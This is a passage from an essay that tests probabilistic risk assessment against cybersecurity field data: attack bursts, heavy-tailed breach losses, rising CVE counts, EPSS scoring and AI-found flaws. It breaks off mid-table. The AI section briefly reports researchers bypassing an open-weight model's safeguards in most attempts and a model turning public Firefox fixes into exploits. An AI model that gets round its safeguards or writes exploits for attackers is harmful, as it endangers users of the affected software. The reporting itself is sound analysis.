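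Holm also found that later intrusions came faster than first ones, the opposite of what one would expect if computers' owners learned from the experience. Perhaps an intruder leaves something behind that makes the next intrusion easier, in which case a more thorough clean-up would help. Or perhaps some computers were always at higher risk, for example because their users open every attachment, and these make up most of the computers with several intrusions. A better clean-up would then change little. Staff may also watch a computer more closely after its first alarm and so notice more intrusions. Whichever explanation is right, an estimate for a particular computer should take its history into account, which a Poisson model does not do.

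### Attacks on decoys

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so researchers can count every connection to it as an attack. *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016) covers 166 decoy addresses over five periods in 2010 and 2011, 220 days in all. Together, the decoys received an average of about 10,000 to 32,000 attacks an hour, depending on the period.

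The attacks on the decoys came in bursts. In the spring of 2011 they averaged 20,382 an hour. If they had followed a Poisson process, the standard deviation would have been 143, but it was about 8,500. In the worst hour, when attackers were guessing passwords, the decoys received 196,210 attacks. None of the 830 series of attacks, one for each address in each period, fitted a Poisson process.

In 576 of the series, Zhan and colleagues found long-range dependence, meaning that the correlation between one hour and later hours fades very slowly. The dependence remained in 575 series when they counted only each attacker's first attack on an address, which excluded the repeated attempts they had suspected as the cause. They could not establish what caused it.

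Long-range dependence makes an average rate much harder to estimate. If the hours are independent, an analyst can halve the error by collecting four times as much data. With dependence, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(H−1), where n is the number of hours and H is the Hurst parameter, which ranges from 0.5 (no long-range dependence) to 1. For the whole network, H averaged about 0.8 in two of the periods. At that value, halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

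The same dependence makes short-term forecasts possible, since busy hours tend to follow busy hours. In two periods, a model that allowed for it predicted the number of attacks five hours ahead with an error of about 21%. At ten hours, the errors rose to 87% and 102%, while always predicting zero attacks would have given an error of 100%. In two other periods, the error exceeded 50% even one hour ahead. At best, such forecasts could help a company decide how many people to put on the evening shift.

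The honeypot data also cover only attempted attacks. The decoys imitated weak services, and the researchers counted even unfinished connections, so the figures can help estimate the threat term in the product formula but not how often attacks succeed. They are unlikely to include attacks aimed at a particular company, because those attackers have no reason to try an unrelated decoy.

### A few favourite vulnerabilities

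Attackers use some vulnerabilities far more than others. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* analysed 75.7 million attacks on 374 vulnerabilities. The security company Symantec recorded these attacks between July 2009 and December 2012, mostly on consumers' computers.

| Software | Exploited vulnerabilities | Attacks using the top 5% | Attacks using the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
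| Windows | 87 | 91% | 97% |
| Office and email programs | 146 | 94% | 98% |
| Browsers | 55 | 68% | 91% |
| Plugins such as Flash Player | 86 | 24% | 31% |

About four Windows vulnerabilities drew some 43 million attacks, while the other 83 averaged roughly 50,000 each. The average for all 87 is about 540,000, which is ten times too high for the typical vulnerability and twenty times too low for the four most attacked. Allodi therefore criticises rules that require owners to fix every flaw with a high severity score, because the score does not show whether attackers use a flaw constantly or ignore it.

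The data ruled out an exponential distribution of attacks, but outside plugins a Pareto and a log-normal fitted about equally well. The fits also used few data points, 64 vulnerabilities for Windows and 19 for browsers, because only those above a minimum number of attacks could be included.

Allodi suggested that attackers avoid unnecessary work, and Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this into a mathematical model. It covers mass attackers, who want to infect many computers and do not care whose. If an exploit works on a fraction θ of N computers, and owners patch them at a rate λ, the number still open after time t is

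Nθe^(−λt)

A new exploit has a fixed upfront cost, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. Attackers therefore wait until a new exploit would reach enough additional computers to recover that cost.

Suppose an exploit works on a million computers, each worth ten cents to the attacker, and owners patch a tenth of the remaining vulnerable computers every month. A new exploit that also works on the patched computers costs $50,000, so the attacker needs 500,000 patched computers to recover the cost. Owners have patched about 469,000 after six months and about 522,000 after seven, so the attacker switches in the seventh month. An exploit for another flaw in the same version of the program would reach no additional computers while the old one still worked on all of them, so the attacker has no reason to buy it.

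Allodi and colleagues compared the model with more than two million records of successive attacks on Symantec's customers. Successive attacks most often used the same vulnerability. Even attacks 1,000 days apart used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. In Internet Explorer, attackers often used two flaws in the same version, contrary to the model's prediction. The exception came from a single pair of flaws whose exploits shared nearly all their code, so the second took almost no extra work to write. That explanation fits the model, but the researchers found it only after seeing the exception. The results for server software were mixed.

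The model explains the general pattern better than it predicts the size of an attack. Its variables had the expected effects, but they explained less than 2% of the variation in the number of computers attacked, and about 13% once the researchers added information about the users. The researchers also acknowledge other explanations, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits.

Still, this is the kind of analysis the National Research Council wanted for bioterrorism, one that derives the attacker's choice instead of assuming it. It also shows when past frequencies should stop applying. If owners all patch the favourite vulnerability, attackers have a reason to move to another. If AI agents make new exploits cheap, attackers have less reason to wait. An attacker who can use any vulnerability immediately is the model's special case in which new exploits cost nothing.

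### Losses that have no stable average

For the consequence term, the main difficulty is the heavy tail, a distribution in which rare, very large values make up much of the total. The Pareto distribution is the standard example. If x is now the smallest loss, the chance that a loss exceeds v is (x/v)^α. When α is greater than 1, the expected loss is

αx / (α − 1)

| α | Expected loss | If the smallest loss is $100,000 |
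|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2x | $200,000 |
| 1.5 | 3x | $300,000 |
| 1.2 | 6x | $600,000 |
| 1.1 | 11x | $1.1 million |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

Lowering α from 1.2 to 1.1 nearly doubles the expected loss, and estimation errors of that size are hard to avoid. The standard error of α is roughly α/√n for n recorded losses, so an analyst with 100 losses and an estimate of 1.2 has a 95% range of about 0.96 to 1.44. If the smallest loss is $100,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from about $330,000 to infinity.

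If a loss distribution has an infinite mean, the average of the recorded losses does not settle as more data come in, because sooner or later a new loss exceeds most of the earlier ones combined. No company can lose an infinite amount, so the real expected loss is finite, but it depends on the largest possible loss, which is usually what the analyst knows least about.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a heavy tail in the sizes of 956 thefts and losses of personal data, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 stolen identities per incident, the sizes followed a power law with exponent α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed, and it was much the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical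 institutions. With α = 0.7 and a constant rate of incidents, the total number of stolen identities typically grows as t^(1/0.7), where t is the length of the observation period, so it rises by a factor of about 2.7 when the period doubles.

*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, a larger study by Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. The exponents were even lower, but the study found evidence of a maximum breach size, estimated at about 200 million records by 2015. A maximum makes the mean finite. In the simplest version of their model, with α = 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million records, the average large breach exposes 3.1 million records. By the same formula, doubling the maximum raises the average to about 4.5 million, even though breaches of ordinary size remain almost as common.

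Losses within one organisation can be less heavy-tailed. Kuypers and Maillart, in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*, analysed 60,767 incidents at a large American organisation over about six years, measuring each by the hours staff spent on it. The tail exponent was about 1.5, so the mean is finite. The 100 largest incidents still took a quarter of the hours, and in one six-month period a single incident took 2,762 of the 11,774 hours.

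The organisation also changed the tail of its own distribution by encrypting its laptops' disks. Before encryption, a few extreme cases had taken 45% of the time spent on lost and stolen devices. Afterwards, there were no such extreme cases. Encryption doesn't stop people from losing laptops, so a risk estimate based only on the number of incidents would have missed most of the benefit.

Events that hit many companies at once have a heavier tail. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims, and found more than 150. They measured size by the number of insured victims because they could not determine the full economic loss from the claims. The exponent, in the form used here, was 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times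 as rare. If losses are proportional to the number of victims, each tenfold range of sizes contributes about 1.8 times as much to the expected annual loss as the range below it.

The largest event in the claims was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues estimated that an event 100 times as large would happen on average once every 206 years, but the estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years. A log-normal distribution, which makes extreme events rarer, fitted the data about as well.

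Historical losses allow only a rough check of the model, which predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the record contains nine such events in 28 years, but most of the losses date from before 2005. If it cost $1.7 billion, there has been only one such event since 2005. How accurate the forecast looks therefore depends heavily on how the analyst converts victims into dollars and which years are counted.

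### What a defender of probability can still claim

Log-normal counts, Pareto losses and long-range dependence can all be modelled probabilistically, and an analyst can simulate a year's incidents with such models almost as easily as with a Poisson process. These results therefore do not show that attacks lack a probability distribution. The field data refute an assumption that many analysts make for convenience but that PRA does not require.

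A Poisson process may work for some purposes. Kuypers and Maillart found that it fitted the times between larger incidents at the organisation they studied. Incidents that took more than six hours of work came every three days on average, and those over 24 hours came every 24 days. This is consistent with the honeypot results, because severe incidents are a small fraction of a huge number of events, and such a small fraction often looks random even when the events come in bursts.

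But there is little evidence about the incidents that matter most. Those that took more than 720 hours occurred about every 466 days, so the data can include only about five of them, too few to rule out many other patterns. Weekly counts at the organisation's nine busiest sites were also correlated, at 0.24 to 0.60, so an analyst who treated the sites as independent would underestimate the chance of a bad week at all of them at once.

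Heavy tails are also less of a problem for a PRA that reports how often losses exceed each size instead of a single expected loss. Under Maillart and Sornette's estimate of 0.7 for the tail exponent α, about 4% of breaches above 70,000 identities exceed seven million. If α is 0.6 or 0.8 instead, the share is 6.3% or 2.5%. A manager can plan with that range, whereas the expected size is infinite at all three values unless someone assumes a maximum. This gives defenders of PRA a good answer to the heavy-tail objection, but they have to give up annual loss expectancy to use it.

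The case for probability is strongest for opportunistic attacks, which are fairly regular in aggregate because mass attackers are slow to replace the few exploits they favour. A company can reasonably use data on these attacks to decide how many people it needs to clean infected laptops, or which vulnerabilities to patch this week.

### What the records leave out

Every record of intrusions omits those that nobody noticed, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a company suffers 1,000 opportunistic intrusions and 50 targeted ones, and its alarms catch 90% of the first kind but only 20% of the second. Its records will contain 900 opportunistic intrusions and 10 targeted ones. Targeted intrusions will make up about 1% of the records, although they were almost 5% of all intrusions. Holm's alerts and Symantec's sensors both have this problem, because the software doesn't record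 attacks it doesn't recognise.

Allodi limits the conclusions to untargeted attacks, partly because consumers rarely face targeted ones and a single targeted attack would go unnoticed among 75.7 million others. The finding that attacks concentrate on a few vulnerabilities could therefore mislead a power company worried about a foreign intelligence service. If the company patched only those few, the intelligence service could still exploit the rest.

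Records of losses depend on who has to report them. Maillart and Sornette thought their data missed many small thefts, and in Wheatley and colleagues' data almost 40% of the breaches had no known size. The largest breaches can be missing too. In 2013 intruders stole data from Yahoo, but the company did not disclose this until 2016, and it later put the total at three billion accounts. That is fifteen times the maximum Wheatley and colleagues had estimated from breaches reported by April 2015.

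Reporting rules can also create patterns in incident data. At the organisation Kuypers and Maillart studied, the number of recorded incidents rose ever faster, but part of the rise followed a 2012 rule that staff must open a ticket for every event, however small.

Many recorded losses did not come from attacks. Negligence, such as losing a laptop, exposed personal data twice as often as malicious attacks did, according to Berkeley Lab's description of a study by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest. A faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, one of the four largest events in Henderson and colleagues' claims data. An insurer may want to count such accidents because it has to pay for them, but including them makes the data look more like ordinary failures and is little help in estimating what a determined attacker would do.

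## Field data on how fast threats and vulnerabilities change

Even a complete record of attacks helps a forecaster only if the future resembles the past. Braband's third objection was that it may not in IT security, because someone can discover a new vulnerability at any time. Public records since 1999 make it possible to test this.

Threats can change in three ways. A trend is a gradual rise or fall, such as criminals getting faster computers every year. A break is a sudden jump when a flaw or a technique becomes known. A reaction is a change that the defence causes, as when burglars switch to the windows after an owner strengthens the door.

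### The cost of averaging a rising number

Suppose a company has 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 incidents in five successive years. An analyst who assumes stationarity averages these and expects 62 next year. If the number doubles again, there will be 320. At $10,000 per incident, the company will have budgeted $620,000 for $3.2 million in losses.

Including older data makes this error worse. The average of the last two years (120) and the figure for the last year (160) are both closer to 320 than the five-year average is. If the process were stationary, the analyst would be right to use every year available.

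The analyst could instead fit the trend and forecast 320. But if incidents level off at 160, that forecast will be double the actual number. The analyst can't tell which will happen from the five numbers alone, and also needs to know what is driving the growth.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities since 1999

The longest public series is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which has assigned a number to each publicly known flaw it records since September 1999. Each flaw counts once, regardless of how many attackers use it, if any. Feutrill, Roughan and colleagues, in *A Queueing Solution to Reduce Delay in Processing of Disclosed Vulnerabilities*, divide the series into three eras. The list was still becoming established in the first era, which lasted until 2005. The second began that year, when the new US National Vulnerability Database adopted the list as its reference, and the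 third began in 2017, when the number of new entries jumped.

Lidestri and Rowe's *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses 68,667 vulnerabilities from the national database for 2018 to 2021. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives the latest CVE counts from the site CVE.ICU.

| Period | Disclosed vulnerabilities per year | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2017 | about 5,900 on average | Feutrill and colleagues |
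| 2018 to 2021 | about 17,200 on average | Lidestri and Rowe |
| 2025 | 48,150 | KIberblick |
| 2026, to 14 November | 97,664 so far, a rate of about 112,000 | KIberblick |

Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. Around 2017 the CVE programme let many more organisations issue CVE numbers. In February 2024 the Linux kernel developers began issuing their own, and they give one to almost any bug fix that might matter for security.

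Still, neither an average of past years nor a reasonable trend would have come close to the 2026 figure. The count grew about 21% a year from the 2018–2021 average to 2025, which gives a forecast of about 58,000 for 2026. FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 66,000. According to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), the count passed 66,000 in September.

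These figures measure discovery, though, and Ozment's complaint that nobody records how hard people search applies to them too. In Lidestri and Rowe's data on operating systems, half of the flaws had existed for more than 3.7 years before anyone disclosed them. Finding such a flaw doesn't make the software weaker, and users are safer once they install the fix. The doubling in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that software became twice as vulnerable.

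### Bursts that look like trends

Disclosures also vary much more from week to week than a constant rate would produce. Between 2005 and 2017 they averaged 114 a week, with a standard deviation of about 58. A Poisson process with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 11. One reason for the difference is that a few companies publish many flaws at once. The ten largest of 17,619 vendors accounted for 31% of the listed flaws.

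Feutrill and colleagues also found long-range dependence, meaning correlation that fades slowly, as Zhan and colleagues had in attacks on decoys. They estimated the Hurst parameter at 0.66 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.74). At that value, halving the error of an average takes nearly eight times as much data, compared with four times as much with independent data.

The hydrologist Harold Hurst discovered this pattern in the Nile, which had long runs of high floods followed by long runs of drought, so it can arise without an adversary. It can also arise without any change in the underlying process, because a stationary process with long-range dependence can stay above its average for years. An analyst who sees five bad years in a row may be looking at a trend or at a long run above an unchanged average. Conversely, a sudden shift in the average, such as one caused by a change in who may issue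 CVE numbers, can look like long-range dependence in a statistical test.

For 2026 there is little doubt. Disclosures are running at about 2,150 a week, which is far too many for a burst around 114.

Bursts of new flaws also cause the NIST analysts who describe and score them to fall behind. In Feutrill and colleagues' simulation, more than 40% of flaws waited longer for a score than attackers typically take to exploit one. Handling the newest flaws first, which requires no forecast of how many will arrive, cut that share to 4% but made a few flaws wait a very long time.

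### Exploited vulnerabilities and the time to first attack

Attackers never use most of the flaws on the list, so the number they do use is a better guide to danger. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since November 2021. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. CISA counts each flaw in the year it enters the catalogue, which may be long after the first attack. CISA first added a large backlog of old flaws, so the yearly counts are comparable only from about 2023.

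CISA added just under 190 flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2023 and about the same number in 2024, even though disclosures rose by more than a third. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions in 2026 by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader catalogue of exploited flaws than CISA's, with 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. They make up about 1.4% of the year's disclosures, and KIberblick reports that this share has stayed steady. If so, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with disclosures, while CISA's list grew by only about half. Neither catalogue includes attacks that nobody noticed. The 2026 share will rise because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

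The number of exploited flaws is clearly not stationary, but its ratio to disclosures may be. If so, a forecaster who expects 150,000 disclosures could expect about 2,100 exploited flaws. But the ratio could also change, for instance if AI tools find mostly minor flaws that no attacker wants.

Consistent data covers a shorter period for the time from disclosure to first attack than for the other measures. VulnCheck's median for exploited flaws was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The drop probably overstates how much faster attackers have become. If VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of the first attack, a surge of disclosures would lower the median even if attackers were no faster, because more of the flaws available to them would be new. If it groups flaws by the date of disclosure, the 2026 figure leaves out any flaws disclosed that spring that attackers first use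 in 2027.

Older figures can't extend VulnCheck's series because they measure something else. Lidestri and Rowe found a median of one day between disclosure and the publication of exploit code for 322 operating-system flaws, but they used a public database to which researchers and security testers contribute, while VulnCheck looks for real attacks. Combining the two would make it look as if attackers had slowed down from one day to 120.

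### What AI has changed

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the flood of disclosures in 2026. The best-known programme is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Yet VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

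Some of that gap is probably delay, since developers usually want to confirm and fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. If so, next year's CVE figures will include flaws that the models found this year. But many findings may be too minor for a CVE number. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many reports that since 26 October they have handled those of low and medium severity in public. More than 90% of the reports they had received in recent years were below high severity.

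AI models have also become better at cyberattacks. Lyptus Research measured how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, this rose from 30 seconds in 2019 to roughly three hours in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months since 2024. One model went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace, so an assessor who tests with a small token budget may underestimate what attackers can currently do.

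The makers of the strongest models can restrict who uses them, but nobody can do so for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Several groups have measured how long such models take to catch up:

| Who measured | Lag of open-weight models in cyber ability |
|---|---|
| AISI, through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, more recently | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | about 5.7 months |
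| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The groups used different tests, so the table doesn't show that the gap has widened again since AISI's later measurement.

Epoch AI's figure is for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but even if their figures are too high, an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

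The lag makes changes in attackers' abilities easier to foresee. If a closed model can break into a certain type of network in April, an assessor should expect attackers to be able to do the same by about the end of the year. This forecast doesn't cover how many attackers will try or whom they will target.

### Two sets of cryptographic findings

A power company may change its software every month, but it relies on encryption algorithms that have stayed the same for decades. Late in 2026, AI models found weaknesses in two kinds of cryptography, and news coverage often confused the two.

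On 30 November, Anthropic published a set of findings about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient. These standards are meant to replace older methods that a large quantum computer could break. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured-lattice problems in a time that grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had expected this time to grow much faster with n.

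This attack does not break the new standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security by adding components. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It recommended going ahead with the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

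The other findings are unpublished and concern cryptography already in use. On 2 December the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed them. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was at first unclear whether the officials meant the lattice research. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's new standards.

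Outsiders still don't know which algorithms are weak. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods it had never approved for those networks, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It didn't say that anyone had broken them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that this leaves the public and security specialists to work from small clues.

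The unpublished findings are a clear case of a break. The two companies said the weaknesses "have always existed", so the algorithms did not change between January and December. An analyst counting successful attacks over the past decades might have found none and put the yearly probability near zero. But that record only showed that the people who had tried, and whose results were public, had failed. It is much weaker evidence of security once an attacker can use a model that is better at mathematics than those people were.

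Both companies had expected to finish moving to the new algorithms in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. NIST also called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

A break in cryptography can also expose messages sent years earlier. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a hospital sends encrypted patient records over the internet for ten years and an adversary stores them all. If the encryption fails in the tenth year, the adversary can read all ten years' records. An assessor who multiplied each year's chance of a break by the value of that year's records would leave out most of the loss.

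### Attackers who learn from the fix

Defenders can also reveal a flaw by repairing it. Mozilla publishes the source code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the updates reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to work out what such fixes repaired. The model produced working exploits for six recent Firefox releases, each for about $1,000 in computing. The exploits could have let an attacker read files and steal passwords from a user who merely loaded a web page.

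In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. That deadline doesn't help against exploits for flaws that Mozilla hasn't yet patched, because agencies have no update to install.

In Allodi and colleagues' model, mass attackers also switch to new exploits sooner when exploits are cheaper. In the earlier example, a new exploit cost $50,000 and the attacker waited until the seventh month to switch. At $1,000, the attacker needs only 10,000 patched computers to recover the cost, and owners patch that many in about three days. A company that expected, based on past data, half a year of relief after patching would be badly wrong.

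However, Ament and colleagues didn't observe criminals doing this in their experiment. Reactions are harder to find in field data than trends or breaks, because the records show that attacks changed but rarely why. If attacks on a flaw stop after owners patch it, the attackers may have moved to another flaw or lost interest in those victims.

### Old flaws and familiar methods

Much about attacks changes slowly. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers often keep using the same exploit for years. In VulnCheck's data, the first known attack came more than 80 days after disclosure for half of the exploited flaws. By then a fix usually exists. In Lidestri and Rowe's data, which cover only operating systems, vendors had released three quarters of the patches within eight days of disclosure.

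Many intruders don't need a software flaw. In 2021 criminals used a leaked password for an old remote-access account to get into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States. The account didn't require a second proof of identity. An assessor could have warned about this method twenty years earlier.

Flaws also last for years. In operating systems, the median time from product release to patch was 3.86 years, and Lidestri and Rowe estimated that 18% of these flaws last more than ten years. So last year's incidents are still a fair guide to which weaknesses opportunistic attackers will use, even when the number of attacks is hard to predict from them.

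### What hurricane and epidemic models can handle

Defenders of PRA can reply that nature isn't stationary either. Hurricane modellers let the expected number of storms depend on the temperature of the sea, and no epidemiologist forecasts next week's cases by averaging the past year. In a simple epidemic model, the number of new infections per hour is

βI(1 − I/N)

where I is the number already infected, N is the number who can catch the disease, and β is how many others each infected person would infect per hour if everyone else were still healthy. Infections grow exponentially at first and then slow down as healthy targets run out. The same equation describes a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In July 2001 the Code Red worm followed roughly this curve and infected some 359,000 computers in less than a day.

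Such models handle trends well when the modeller knows what drives them. Without that knowledge, plausible growth rates soon produce very different forecasts. One study gives two doubling times for the ability of AI models to attack, 9.8 months and 5.7 months. Over three years, the first would mean about 13-fold growth and the second about 80-fold. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time. Early in such a rise, the data fit endless growth about as well as growth that levels off, so a railway buying signalling equipment to use for 25 years can't rely on either extrapolation.

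Breaks are harder to model, but an analyst can include them as random jumps. If a flaw as widespread as Log4Shell appeared about once in five years, an insurer could assume a 20% chance of one each year and keep enough money in reserve. The model wouldn't predict which product will have the flaw, so it would be little help to the owner of a particular system. It also relies on past jumps being a fair sample of future ones, which is doubtful when the next jump comes from a new tool. After a break, the analyst can at least discard the old data and estimate again.

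Hurricane models offer no guidance on reactions, because storms don't respond to defences. Epidemics are a closer comparison, since people stay at home when cases rise and viruses evolve around vaccines, and epidemiologists have had to model these responses. But a virus changes through blind mutation and selection, while an attacker can study a fix on the day it appears and plan around it. To predict an attacker's response, a model has to include what the attacker knows and wants, and what the alternatives cost. Allodi and colleagues had data on millions of attacks from which to estimate some of these factors for mass attackers, but they still explained little of the variation in attack size. No outsider has comparable data on an intelligence service that attacks a few chosen companies.

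## Forecasts checked against outcomes, and what insurers have learned

The simplest way to test probability estimates is to write them down in advance and then count how often the events happen. Verendel looked for such tests in 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 in which researchers had tried to measure security (*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, 2009). Few of the researchers had compared their method with data from real systems.

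### Ninety papers and few tests

Verendel also recorded which assumptions the researchers had made. Some papers made several of them:

| Assumption | Papers, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Rational agents (people choose whatever serves their interests best) | 21 |
| Independence | 19 |
| Additivity (the total is the sum of the parts) | 16 |
| Stationarity | 14 |

Critics of PRA mostly attack the last three assumptions, but each appears in at most about a fifth of the papers. Many critics themselves need the most common assumption, that agents are rational. For example, the National Research Council's committee wanted analysts to work out which attack would serve terrorists best, which helps only if terrorists choose their attacks on that basis.

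Verendel's main complaint was that researchers had taken many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that these held for systems in operation. Verendel called the claim that numbers can represent security correctly a "weak hypothesis", meaning that nobody had properly confirmed or refuted it, but did not conclude that quantification was hopeless.

Adam Shostack objected in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* that this claim is too broad. Nobody can correctly represent a person's health with numbers either, but doctors can usefully measure many aspects of it. Shostack preferred narrower claims that an experiment could refute, such as that measurement helps keep information confidential. A reader of his blog predicted that anyone who repeated the survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion.

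Later reviews partly support this. In *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu wrote that the problem of measuring security "stubbornly remains open". They found that researchers had been very successful in measuring the strength of building blocks such as ciphers, but much less so for whole systems. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme were somewhat more hopeful in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021). They showed that simple comparisons can make security spending look harmful, because the organisations most attractive to attackers also tend to spend the most. In studies that accounted for threat and exposure, measures of security helped explain which organisations suffered a breach.

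### A probability for every published flaw

The best evidence that security probabilities can work comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). FIRST, the association of security teams, publishes a new EPSS score every day for each flaw on the CVE list. The score is the probability that sensors anywhere in the world will record at least one attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted computer does not have the flaw.

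*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the third version worked. It used 1,477 variables, including the age of the flaw, its vendor, its CVSS answers, mentions on social media and whether anyone had published exploit code. The developers collected 6.4 million records from July 2016 to December 2022, each showing that someone had tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. They trained the final model on data from November 2021 to October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December 2022. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones.

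The daily inputs do not include recent attacks recorded by the sensors, although these are a strong sign of further attacks. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Security companies supply the attack data and also sell it, so a score that revealed recent attacks would give away what they sell. And a model that used recent attacks as an input would rate flaws with no recorded attacks as nearly safe, even though the sensors may have missed some. FIRST therefore tells anyone who has evidence that attackers are using a flaw to rely on that evidence instead of the score.

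In March 2025 the fourth version added attacks detected by malware analysis and by software on individual computers. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the sensors were then recording attempts on about 12,000 flaws a month. The company, which develops the model, compared EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw that has a CVSS score of 7 or more:

| Rule | Share of flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that attackers tried |
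|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS, set to similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. The third version scored 0.78 on a measure of this type in December 2022, but that score is not directly comparable because the developers have since added new kinds of attack for EPSS to predict.

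A risk calculation needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a score of 0.05, attackers should try about 50 of them. When Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws by their scores in the third version, the share that attackers tried closely followed the predictions. The Brier score, which measures prediction error, was 0.0162. Attackers ignore most flaws, so even a crude forecast gets a low score. They tried about 8,000 of the 192,000 flaws that month, so giving every flaw the same 4.2% probability would have scored about 0.040, more than twice the error of EPSS.

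### A test by outsiders

In *Ties at the Top* (2026), Gianluca Martinuz and Paolo Ceravolo, who had no part in developing EPSS, imagined an owner who considers each new flaw 30 days after publication and can examine only 5% of them. They then checked which flaws CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
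|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

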